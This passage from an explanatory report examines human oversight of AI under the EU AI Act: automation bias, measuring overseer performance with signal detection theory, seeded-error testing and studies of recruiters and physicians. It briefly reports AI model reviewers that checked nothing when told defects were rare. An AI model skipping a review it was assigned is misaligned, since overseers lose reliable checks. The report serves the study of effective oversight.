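The fact that awareness is a state of mind does not by itself make point (b) unenforceable, since courts already establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal law. A provider could object that it only has to *enable* awareness and is not responsible for what the recruiter does with the information. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that this requirement would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the awareness measures had worked. If overseers turn out to be biased, that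 could therefore be evidence that the provider or the deployer failed in its duty.

But someone would first have to show that they were biased. If the recruiter confirms the tool's rejection of a well-qualified applicant, she may have trusted the score blindly, or she may have read the CV carefully and made the same mistake as the tool. A single confirmation is consistent with either explanation.

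The effect of automation bias is easier to estimate across many decisions. If recruiters working alone wrongly reject 10 in every 100 suitable applicants, but reject 40 in 100 when the tool wrongly recommends it, the tool's advice accounts for about 30 of those 40 rejections. Nobody could say which 30, so an applicant who sues over one rejection still could not prove that bias caused it. The comparison also requires recruiters who work without the tool, and a deployer that has automated its hiring may no longer have any.

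Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a disputed oversight process as an experiment would usually cost too much. Standardised tests might one day make this cheaper, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour. The remaining option is expert testimony, in which a psychologist could review what the overseers knew about the bias and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. The EU's Court of Justice relies heavily on the evidence the parties submit, and in past cases with uncertain science it has looked at the experts' credentials and at who employs them.

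Time stamps may be a limited guide to how carefully people check an AI's output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure, whether they judged it correctly or not. Hundreds of approvals at two seconds each would still be strong evidence of careless checking, but an ordinary log would not show which mistakes were careless.

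Many decisions also lack an agreed right answer, or ground truth. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider states that it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's own measure. But the deployer may reasonably consider the process fair, since one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. EU non-discrimination law depends more on context than on such ratios and does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure. If the overseer approves the list, it is unclear whether she has made a mistake at all, let alone one caused by automation bias. The problem is worse in court proceedings, where the outcome of one legal procedure can be checked only by another.

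### Hearing of the bias, knowing about it and resisting it

A test of point (b) could check one of three things. An inspector could read the instructions and training records to check that the provider told overseers about automation bias. A short quiz could test whether overseers know about it and have a realistic idea of how often the system fails. Or an examiner could show them wrong outputs among correct ones and see whether they rely on the system less when it is wrong. Passing one of these tests is poor evidence of passing the next.

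*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of light and dark cells. A patient was ill if one particular colour was in the majority. A fictitious AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them, always those with the same mix of colours. Some participants read a warning beforehand. In the first experiment, it said that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, and in the other two, that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

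| Experiment | Errors on wrongly advised samples, with warning | Without warning | Without AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 2: 198 people recruited online | about 17% | about 30% | not tested |
| 3: 243 people recruited online | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments, although in the first the difference was significant only in the later part of the AI-assisted phase. In the third, the general warning used in the second made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Over 80% of the people with AI advice had noticed that the AI made errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. On the samples where the AI's advice was wrong, even people who had read the warning made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

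In the first experiment too, people who better estimated how often the AI was wrong were not better at rejecting its wrong advice. Another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information as the warning. They made errors on 20% of the samples where the advice was wrong and guessed that the AI was wrong 35% of the time. The people who had received no figure made the best estimate, 22%, and would have scored highest on a quiz about the system's reliability, but they followed the most wrong advice.

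The third experiment offers some support for warnings. After the experimenters switched the AI off, people who had read the warning no longer differed significantly from those who had never had advice, while people without the warning still repeated the AI's mistakes more often. But all of these warnings were about the AI's errors, whereas point (b) is about the overseer's own tendency to defer to the AI, even when she knows it can be wrong.

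### What reduces over-reliance

A warning can also accompany each piece of advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities from pictures. They answered alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Half of the advice was good and half was bad. One group saw a standing reminder to verify the information, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a third received advice that implied the answer without stating it. A control group saw plain advice.

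The experimenters divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. At a ratio of 1, people follow good and bad advice equally often. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions. On those questions, the highlighting and the implied answers made people follow less of the bad advice, but they also tended to make people follow less of the good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That claim is hard to reconcile with the results on the logic questions, where the plain reminder did best.

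Richer interfaces have a similar weakness. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, and it had been right in most of those. The published figures imply that they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Changing how the interface presented the advice altered how often people followed it, but did not help them tell good advice from bad. An inspector who counted only the wrong outputs that overseers reject would give a good rating to an interface that made them suspicious of everything.

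*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes more encouraging results from earlier research. It reports that "cognitive forcing", meaning interface steps that push users to think analytically, reduced over-reliance, and that explanations helped only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, found that several interventions have at best a neutral effect on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and that some have a negative effect.

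The most encouraging recent result comes from medicine. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, they were shown an accuracy rating and a traffic light from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

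Unlike a general warning, a traffic light shows the physician which recommendation to doubt. However, the trial tested both cues together, so it cannot separate their effects. The light also depends on other AI models. If they share ChatGPT's mistake, it may show green, and the physician could then over-rely on both the light and ChatGPT.

All 72 physicians had previous training in AI, but another trial suggests that such training may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Those who received flawed recommendations in half of their cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only correct ones. They could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70%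 did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped, but its results mean that a provider or deployer cannot use a course certificate as proof that overseers will resist wrong advice.

Evidence on accountability is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Beck and colleagues tested a related idea by offering half of their participants a bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because participants were already doing their best. This result is weak evidence about workplaces, where the risk of dismissal can give recruiters a much stronger reason to be careful.

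Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to disagree. Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A tool that makes a recruiter justify each override in a text box produces a useful record, but it may also discourage overrides.

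Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than pay. Sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. A deployer could consider this when choosing overseers, but the provider has no say in that choice.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to professionals, because many of the participants were crowdworkers with little stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and those four all had experts working on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that weak incentives to check the advice explain much of the bias in the other studies. The trial with 44 physicians is a reason for caution about that explanation, although its cases were fictitious too.

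### A modest duty among stronger ones

Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act's weak wording may simply reflect this unsettled science. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, including all relevant biases, so that the duty would develop with the evidence. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep their knowledge up to date. The "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They expect little support for such a costly requirement and suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, instead. The draft standard of 2026 does include a clause on testing for the bias.

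A reference to the state of research would make a bare notice harder to defend, but a provider could still cite evidence selectively. It could cite Vicente and Matute's second experiment in support of a general warning and leave out the third. To prevent this, a standard would have to require the provider to weigh the research as a whole, or to show that the measure works with its own system.

One reply is that critics expect too much of point (b). The other four points in the paragraph already deal with understanding, interpreting, overriding and stopping the system, and point (b) adds only that overseers should know one way their own judgement can fail. On this view, a warning that takes almost no effort and sometimes helps is a sensible minimum, even if effective oversight depends mostly on the other duties.

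Beck and colleagues found that participants corrected 82% of the errors that looked like typing slips, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. That understanding has to come from the overseer's training and from the information that points (a) and (c) require, because a warning about automation bias would not have supplied it.

The reply also fits the words "remain aware" better than a duty to reduce bias would. But if recruiters follow most of the tool's wrong scores after reading the warning, the provider may have complied with point (b) and still have failed to meet paragraph 1's requirement to build a system that people can effectively oversee. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly argue that if awareness proves insufficient, the effectiveness requirement obliges providers and deployers to take proportionate, evidence-based measures. On this reading, an inspector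 could check point (b) with documents and a quiz, but would need to observe overseers' decisions to judge whether oversight is effective.

Data protection law may also apply to over-reliance on automated output. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on an automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that making overseers aware of automation bias does not settle that question. A bank could train every loan officer about the bias and still be taking automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation if the officers keep following the score.

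## How can an overseer's performance be measured?

An overseer can make a mistake by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a correct one. A tester can't identify either mistake from a log of approvals and overrides without also knowing which outputs were wrong. Measuring performance therefore requires cases with a known correct answer, called the ground truth, and a score that accounts for both mistakes.

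*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to measure an overseer's performance. Psychologists use the theory to study how people make yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumour. In oversight, the "signal" is an error in the AI's output, and the overseer judges whether the evidence of an error is strong enough to reject the output.

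### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Every decision then has one of four outcomes.

| | Overseer overrides | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| AI output is correct | False override | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. Neither means much without the other, since an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

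Signal detection theory combines the two rates into two new numbers, sensitivity (*d*′) and the response criterion (*c*):

*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false override rate)

*c* = −[z(hit rate) + z(false override rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for wrong outputs and one for correct ones.

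Sensitivity measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. When *d*′ is 0, she overrides both equally often, so her overrides don't indicate which outputs are wrong. Gaube and colleagues name three things that monitoring depends on, and each suggests a different fix when sensitivity is low. The relevant information may be missing from the screen, the overseer may not notice it, or she may misread it. More training, for example, will not help a loan officer whose screen leaves out the applicant's income.

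The criterion measures how much evidence the overseer requires before she overrides. A value of 0 means she is neutral, a positive value means she leans towards accepting, and a negative value means she leans towards overriding. Instructions, incentives and the effort of overriding can all change it. When Beck and colleagues required participants to enter the correct value for each figure they rejected, participants rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, which is consistent with a higher criterion.

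Measuring accuracy alone can miss such a change. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some received only tools for exploring the evidence, and some worked alone. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they reported a theme, and those who knew more about the task were no less affected. The experiment measured judgements about the puzzles, not the detection of AI errors, so it is only an analogy for oversight, but a bank that tracked only its loan officers' accuracy could overlook a similar shift.

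Published figures need care to compare because researchers define a hit differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting wrong advice, and counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. If a hit instead means overriding wrong advice and a false alarm means overriding correct advice, *d*′ stays the same but *c* changes sign. A *c* of 0.5 would then mean reluctance to override in one study and reluctance to accept in the other.

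### A worked example

In a fictitious example, a bank's credit tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The loan officer who oversees it catches 30 of the wrong ones and overrides 95 of the 950 correct ones.

| | Overrides | Acceptances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Her hit rate is 30/50 = 0.60 and her false override rate is 95/950 = 0.10. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) about −1.28,

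*d*′ = 0.25 + 1.28 ≈ 1.5

*c* = −(0.25 − 1.28) / 2 ≈ 0.5

So the officer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones moderately well, and she leans towards accepting. Yet her oversight raises the bank's wrong decisions from the tool's 50 to 115, made up of 20 errors she missed and 95 correct recommendations she overrode. Correct recommendations are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so even a low rate of false overrides produces many mistakes, and fewer than one in four of her overrides is right.

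The overseer removes 30 errors and adds 95 by wrongly overriding the system, so her oversight is worth having only if a missed error does more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as much harm as a wrongful override.

The bank would need a reason to believe the ratio is that high, because both mistakes leave an applicant with the wrong decision. A creditworthy person who is refused a loan is just as badly off whether the tool or a human refused it. The ratio could still be high if the tool's errors are serious while the officer's wrongful overrides concern borderline files. It could also be high if an override only sends the file to a colleague for a second look, which takes some staff time and perhaps delays the decision by a day.

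The best criterion also depends on these costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, give the standard formula for the best threshold. In simplified form it is

β* = (share of correct outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a wrongful override / cost of a missed error)

β* is the minimum likelihood ratio that justifies an override, meaning how many times more likely the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is correct. In the credit example, the first fraction is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the officer should override only when the evidence is at least 19 times more likely under an error. Her actual threshold, calculated from her *d*′ and *c*, is about 2.2.

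If she followed the rule with the same sensitivity, she would catch about 6 of the 50 errors and wrongly override about 3 correct recommendations. That would leave 47 errors, hardly better than the tool alone. When a missed error and a wrong override are equally harmful, no change in her caution can make her oversight very useful. The bank would have to improve her sensitivity, for instance by giving her better information.

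Her current threshold would be ideal only if a missed error were about 8.6 times as bad as a wrongful override. If it is between 3.2 and 8.6 times as bad, her oversight is better than none, but she should override less often.

A test that counted only catches would mislead the bank into preferring a colleague who catches 40 of the 50 errors but also overrides 232 correct recommendations. Her *d*′ is also about 1.5, so she is no better at recognising errors and just overrides more. Peh and colleagues make the same point about scoring and recommend placing true but surprising statements among the errors, so that a suspicious person loses marks for changing them.

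Some hits are also luck. If the officer overrode a random tenth of all recommendations, she would catch about five errors without recognising any of them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI models as overseers, not people, therefore also counts "right-reason hits", where the overseer names the actual fault. The same check would work with people, though it may discourage overrides.

A test also needs a rule for counting cases where the overseer is unsure. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people can recognise AI in online conversations, left "not sure" answers out of its rates. If a bank similarly left out files that its officers refer to a supervisor, it would omit many of the hardest cases. It could instead count referrals as overrides, since they stop the tool's recommendation from taking effect,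 and also report their number separately.

### How many errors a test needs

The officer's hit rate of 0.60 rests on only 50 errors. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.14

or roughly 0.46 to 0.74. She may be catching fewer than half of the tool's errors or nearly three quarters of them. The false override rate is much more certain, at 0.08 to 0.12, because it rests on 950 cases. Sensitivity inherits the uncertainty of the hit rate, so her *d*′ could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.9.

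For an interval of five percentage points either way, the number of errors has to be

*n* = 1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 369

If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the officer would have to check about 7,400 cases to encounter 369 errors. At a minute per case, that would take 123 hours, or about three working weeks. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, she would need almost 37,000 cases, so measuring how well someone oversees an AI takes longer when the AI is more accurate.

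Smaller tests are still useful for cruder questions. An officer who catches 5 of 50 errors almost certainly has a true hit rate below 25%, so three weeks of testing aren't needed to conclude that her oversight is weak. If a provider's risk file assumes that overseers catch 80% of errors, a result of 30 out of 50 is enough to contradict it, because 80% lies outside the confidence interval.

If an overseer catches all of ten errors, z(1) is infinite and so is *d*′. The correction that Peh and colleagues describe adds half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, which turns 10/10 into 10.5/11, or about 0.95. They also calculate how little a short clean run shows about how often an AI could pass a test item without human skill, and the same arithmetic applies to missed errors. If an overseer catches five out of five, her true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. She would have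 to catch 29 out of 29 to show, with 95% confidence, that she misses fewer than one in ten.

Testing more people helps a provider more than a deployer. Suppose 20 loan officers each face 50 errors. If the 1,000 judgements were independent, the average hit rate would be accurate to within about three points. But if officers' true hit rates typically vary by 15 points around the average, the margin of error grows to about seven points. That may be precise enough for a provider that wants to know how well competent officers perform with its tool. But a bank that wants to know whether one particular officer can do the job still has only her results on 50 errors.

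The choice of cases also adds uncertainty. Peh and colleagues point to a long-standing finding in educational testing that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks she is given. Fifty versions of the same error would therefore make a poor test, even though the formula above treats them like any other 50 errors.

### What happens when errors become common

In a seeded-error test, the tester mixes known wrong outputs into the overseer's cases and counts how many the overseer catches. Planting more errors saves time. If half of the cases contained errors, a test with 369 errors would need only 738 cases and take about 12 hours.

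But people look for errors differently when errors are common. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before they reported one. The standardised difference in this threshold, called the criterion, was 1.80, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably (0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero). Radiologists and security officers did not differ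 reliably from novices in how far their criterion moved. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat weaker. Searching an image is also a different task from checking a loan recommendation.

The pattern extends beyond images of luggage and tumours. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people who label data for AI systems: as targets became more common, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Pooling several people's answers mostly reduced both kinds of error, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of the items were targets, because the individuals shared the same bias and, in one of the studies, already missed more than half of the targets. AI reviewers may respond to error frequency too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment in which an AI model reviewed financial drafts,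 three in four reviewers checked nothing when told that 2% of drafts had a defect.

The credit example shows how much this could distort a test. Suppose the loan officer's sensitivity stays at 1.5, but she becomes neutral in a test where half of the recommendations are wrong, so her criterion falls from 0.5 to 0. She would then catch 78% of the errors in the test, compared with 60% in her daily work, and wrongly override 22% of the correct recommendations.

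If sensitivity is stable, a tester could estimate *d*′ from a short test with many errors and infer the criterion from ordinary work. According to her log, the officer overrides 12.5% of all recommendations. With a *d*′ of 1.5 and a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, only one criterion produces that override rate, and it implies a hit rate of 60%. This method would save much testing, but it requires a good estimate of the tool's error rate, and testers should check that sensitivity stays the same before relying on it for a new kind of task.

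Feedback can also shift the criterion. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that no target was present, so people probably learn to expect none. A deployer that trains overseers with realistic cases and reveals the answer each time could make them more reluctant to override.

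### Seeding errors into real work

A tester can avoid an artificial test session by adding a few deliberate errors to the overseer's normal work. Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags and notifies screeners immediately when they find one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

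Seeding spreads the measurement over weeks, so a bank could reach 369 errors without a special test. At one seeded error per 100 cases, an officer who checks 400 cases a day would reach that number in about 92 working days. The bank would have to make sure that no seeded decision reached a real applicant, and it would find out about a poor overseer rather late.

Seeded errors also change the performance they are supposed to measure. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In some blocks they added 50 displays that all contained a T, raising the overall share to 25%. The students found more of the targets in the original 250 when the extra displays were included. In the fourth experiment, which used two kinds of target, extra displays raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below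 2.2% in both experiments, so people seem to have become better at finding targets, not just more willing to report them.

This side effect helps the deployer, because the test also serves as an oversight measure. However, an authority reading the results should know that the hit rate applies to a workplace where the seeding continues. The benefit may not appear everywhere. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

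The improvement was also narrow. In the fourth experiment, four fifths of the extra displays contained one kind of target, and detection of that target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. A loan officer who often encounters seeded errors in income figures might therefore get better at checking income but still overlook a mistaken identity.

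Errors seeded to test an overseer should resemble the ones the AI actually makes. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a useful design, although it tests AI reviewers of scientific papers. It uses one clean copy of each paper, to detect false alarms, and three copies with seeded errors. The errors are of four types and three levels of severity, from subtle to blatant. Each faulty copy contains only four errors, to stay closer to a typical real paper. The paper acknowledges that its errors may still not match the natural mix. For a credit tool, a provider could use errors found in earlier testing and complaints from rejected applicants, but both sources leave out errors that nobody has noticed yet.

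Producing the errors can be difficult. Peh and colleagues tried instructing an AI model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, and it refused in all five runs. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. They also found that a current model corrected every seeded error in a draft when it was also given the source document. An overseer could therefore pass such a test by pasting the draft and the source into a chatbot, without checking anything herself. The tester should exclude chatbots from the test if she doesn't have one at work. If she does, the test measures her and the chatbot together.

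### Speed, fatigue and comparison with the AI alone

Hit rates don't measure how quickly an overseer intervenes, which can matter most when a system acts in the physical world. If a surgical robot starts to move wrongly, stopping it ten seconds late may be no better than not stopping it. A test should record the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the intervention, and report how many overseers stopped the robot before harm occurred. The average reaction time of those who stopped it would be misleading, because it leaves out overseers who never noticed the problem.

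For decisions about documents, speed is harder to interpret. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds, and the two groups were about equally accurate. Peh and colleagues record time but leave it out of the score, because a person who forwards the AI's output unread will always be the fastest.

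Another useful measurement compares how the AI alone, the overseer alone and the two together perform on the same kind of cases. In the credit example, the tool alone makes 50 errors and the pair makes 115. If the officer alone would make 150, a bank could truthfully report that working with the tool reduces her errors by almost a quarter, while omitting that the tool makes fewer errors without her. The comparison should also weight errors by their cost. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a wrongful override, the tool alone costs the bank 500 units, while the pair costs 20 × 10 + 95 = 295.

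A single average also hides any decline over a shift. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, so an officer's performance in her first hour may be a poor guide to her performance in her seventh. Measuring the decline takes many more errors than measuring the average. With 25 errors in each half of the shift, a difference of up to about 27 percentage points could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 60% to 50%, a tester would need about 385 errors in each half. Collecting that many from one officer would take months, so it is more practical to pool results from many officers and draw conclusions about shift length in general.

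The AI's performance can also decline, and noticing a decline is different from catching a single error. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment with physicians, suggests that they may find it difficult to detect malfunctions in an AI system. A physician might override several bad recommendations and still not realise that the system has deteriorated. A test of this ability has to record when overseers report a fault in the system, and it needs a control group with a stable AI to measure how often people report a deterioration that never happened.

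None of these results stays valid indefinitely. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that findings may not carry over from one context to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test when the system or staff change. An update that removes obvious errors but leaves subtle ones could lower an overseer's hit rate even though the AI has improved.

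### When nobody agrees which outputs are wrong

Every measure so far depends on ground truth, which is often unavailable even for credit decisions. If the tool refuses a loan, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the tool approves a loan and the customer later defaults, the approval may still have been sensible on the information available at the time, and an overseer who accepted it would look careless only in hindsight.

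Seeding avoids this problem because the tester creates the error. If the tester replaces an applicant's income with someone else's, the recommendation rests on a false figure and the overseer should question it. But seeding favours errors that are easy to plant and beyond dispute. These may also be the easiest to catch, as the typing errors were in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

It is even harder to measure how well an overseer detects unfair outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection theory can cover them, but only once someone has chosen a standard of fairness. In a second fictitious example, a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and its tool approves exactly the applicants who would repay, 80 in the first group and 50 in the second. The tool is fair by a standard that requires equal treatment of everyone who would repay, but unfair by one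 that requires equal approval rates. A loan officer who reports the tool as unfair scores a hit under the second standard and a false alarm under the first, so her *d*′ depends on which standard someone else chose.

A tester cannot avoid choosing a standard by applying all of them at once. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at the same time. If violating any of them counted as an error, there might be hardly any correct outputs left to calculate a false override rate from.

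Unfairness towards a group also tends to show only across many decisions, as Gaube and colleagues observe. An officer who sees one file at a time cannot detect it, so her sensitivity on a test of single files would be near zero however attentive she is. The tester would have to show her whole batches and ask whether each one is fair. With 200 decisions per batch, 50 unfair batches amount to 10,000 decisions, and she would need to review fair batches as well. Even then, the interval around her hit rate would be as wide as the one in the credit example.

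A provider can still set a standard in advance and report results against it, for instance that overseers caught 60% of the batches in which approval rates differed by more than 20 points. Other people could repeat the measurement to check it. An authority could then judge how well overseers apply the provider's standard, but whether the standard is the right one is a legal and political question that tests with seeded errors can't answer.

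## How well do people oversee AI when their performance is measured?

Researchers have measured human overseers correcting an AI system's errors, letting them through and adding new ones. Two studies of recruitment found opposite effects. At a Danish job portal, recruiters made an AI's selection of candidates fairer to women. In an experiment in Italy and Germany, professionals who used a discriminatory AI disadvantaged women, while those who decided without it favoured women.

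### Hiring and credit

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI system has shown them 100 recommended candidates first, whom they can consider or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters used the AI's list for 37,070 of them.

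The AI already recommended women less often than men, so Kaya and Bogers did not have to plant errors. It may have learned this from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. They divided the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
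| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – from the list itself | 0.79 |
| – from the recruiters' own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters produced the fairest selection overall when they used the list. But they decided for each vacancy whether to use it, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the vacancies where they used it may differ from the rest. The AI's own recommendations were also slightly fairer for the vacancies where recruiters used them, at 0.71.

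A better test of oversight compares the AI's top recommendations with the people recruiters contacted from the same lists. The ratio rose from 0.71 among the recommendations to 0.79 among those contacted, closing a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. Scrutiny seems to have helped, since the candidates recruiters contacted were a fairer selection than those whose CVs they only opened.

The study's main limitation is that it measured parity, not whether recruiters picked the right people. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. Parity across the whole database may also be the wrong target if the men and women in it work in different occupations.

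The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had added up more numbers or repaid more money.

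About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest used a "generic" AI that took both into account. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals who used AI knew which kind they had, and the experimenters warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

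The professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias in favour of Germans. The generic AI turned the bias against men into one against women. People were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

The participants didn't follow either AI very often. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more with it than without it. They relied on the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, but its discrimination still affected their choices.

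The experiment compared people with an AI to people without one. It did not measure how much the generic AI would have discriminated if it had decided alone, so the overseers may have reduced its bias without removing it. Adding up numbers is also a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals earned only about five euros each.

The two studies also gave people very different opportunities to help. Jobindex recruiters looked at 106 candidates per vacancy on average, opened 24 CVs and could search beyond the AI's list. Their search results hid names, photos and gender. The professionals in the experiment had six facts about each applicant, including gender and nationality, and the AI had already graded all the applicants. In follow-up interviews, some said their strength was judging a candidate's particular situation, but the experiment gave them no further information to judge it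 by. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The effect of wrong advice can be much larger in medicine. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

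| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

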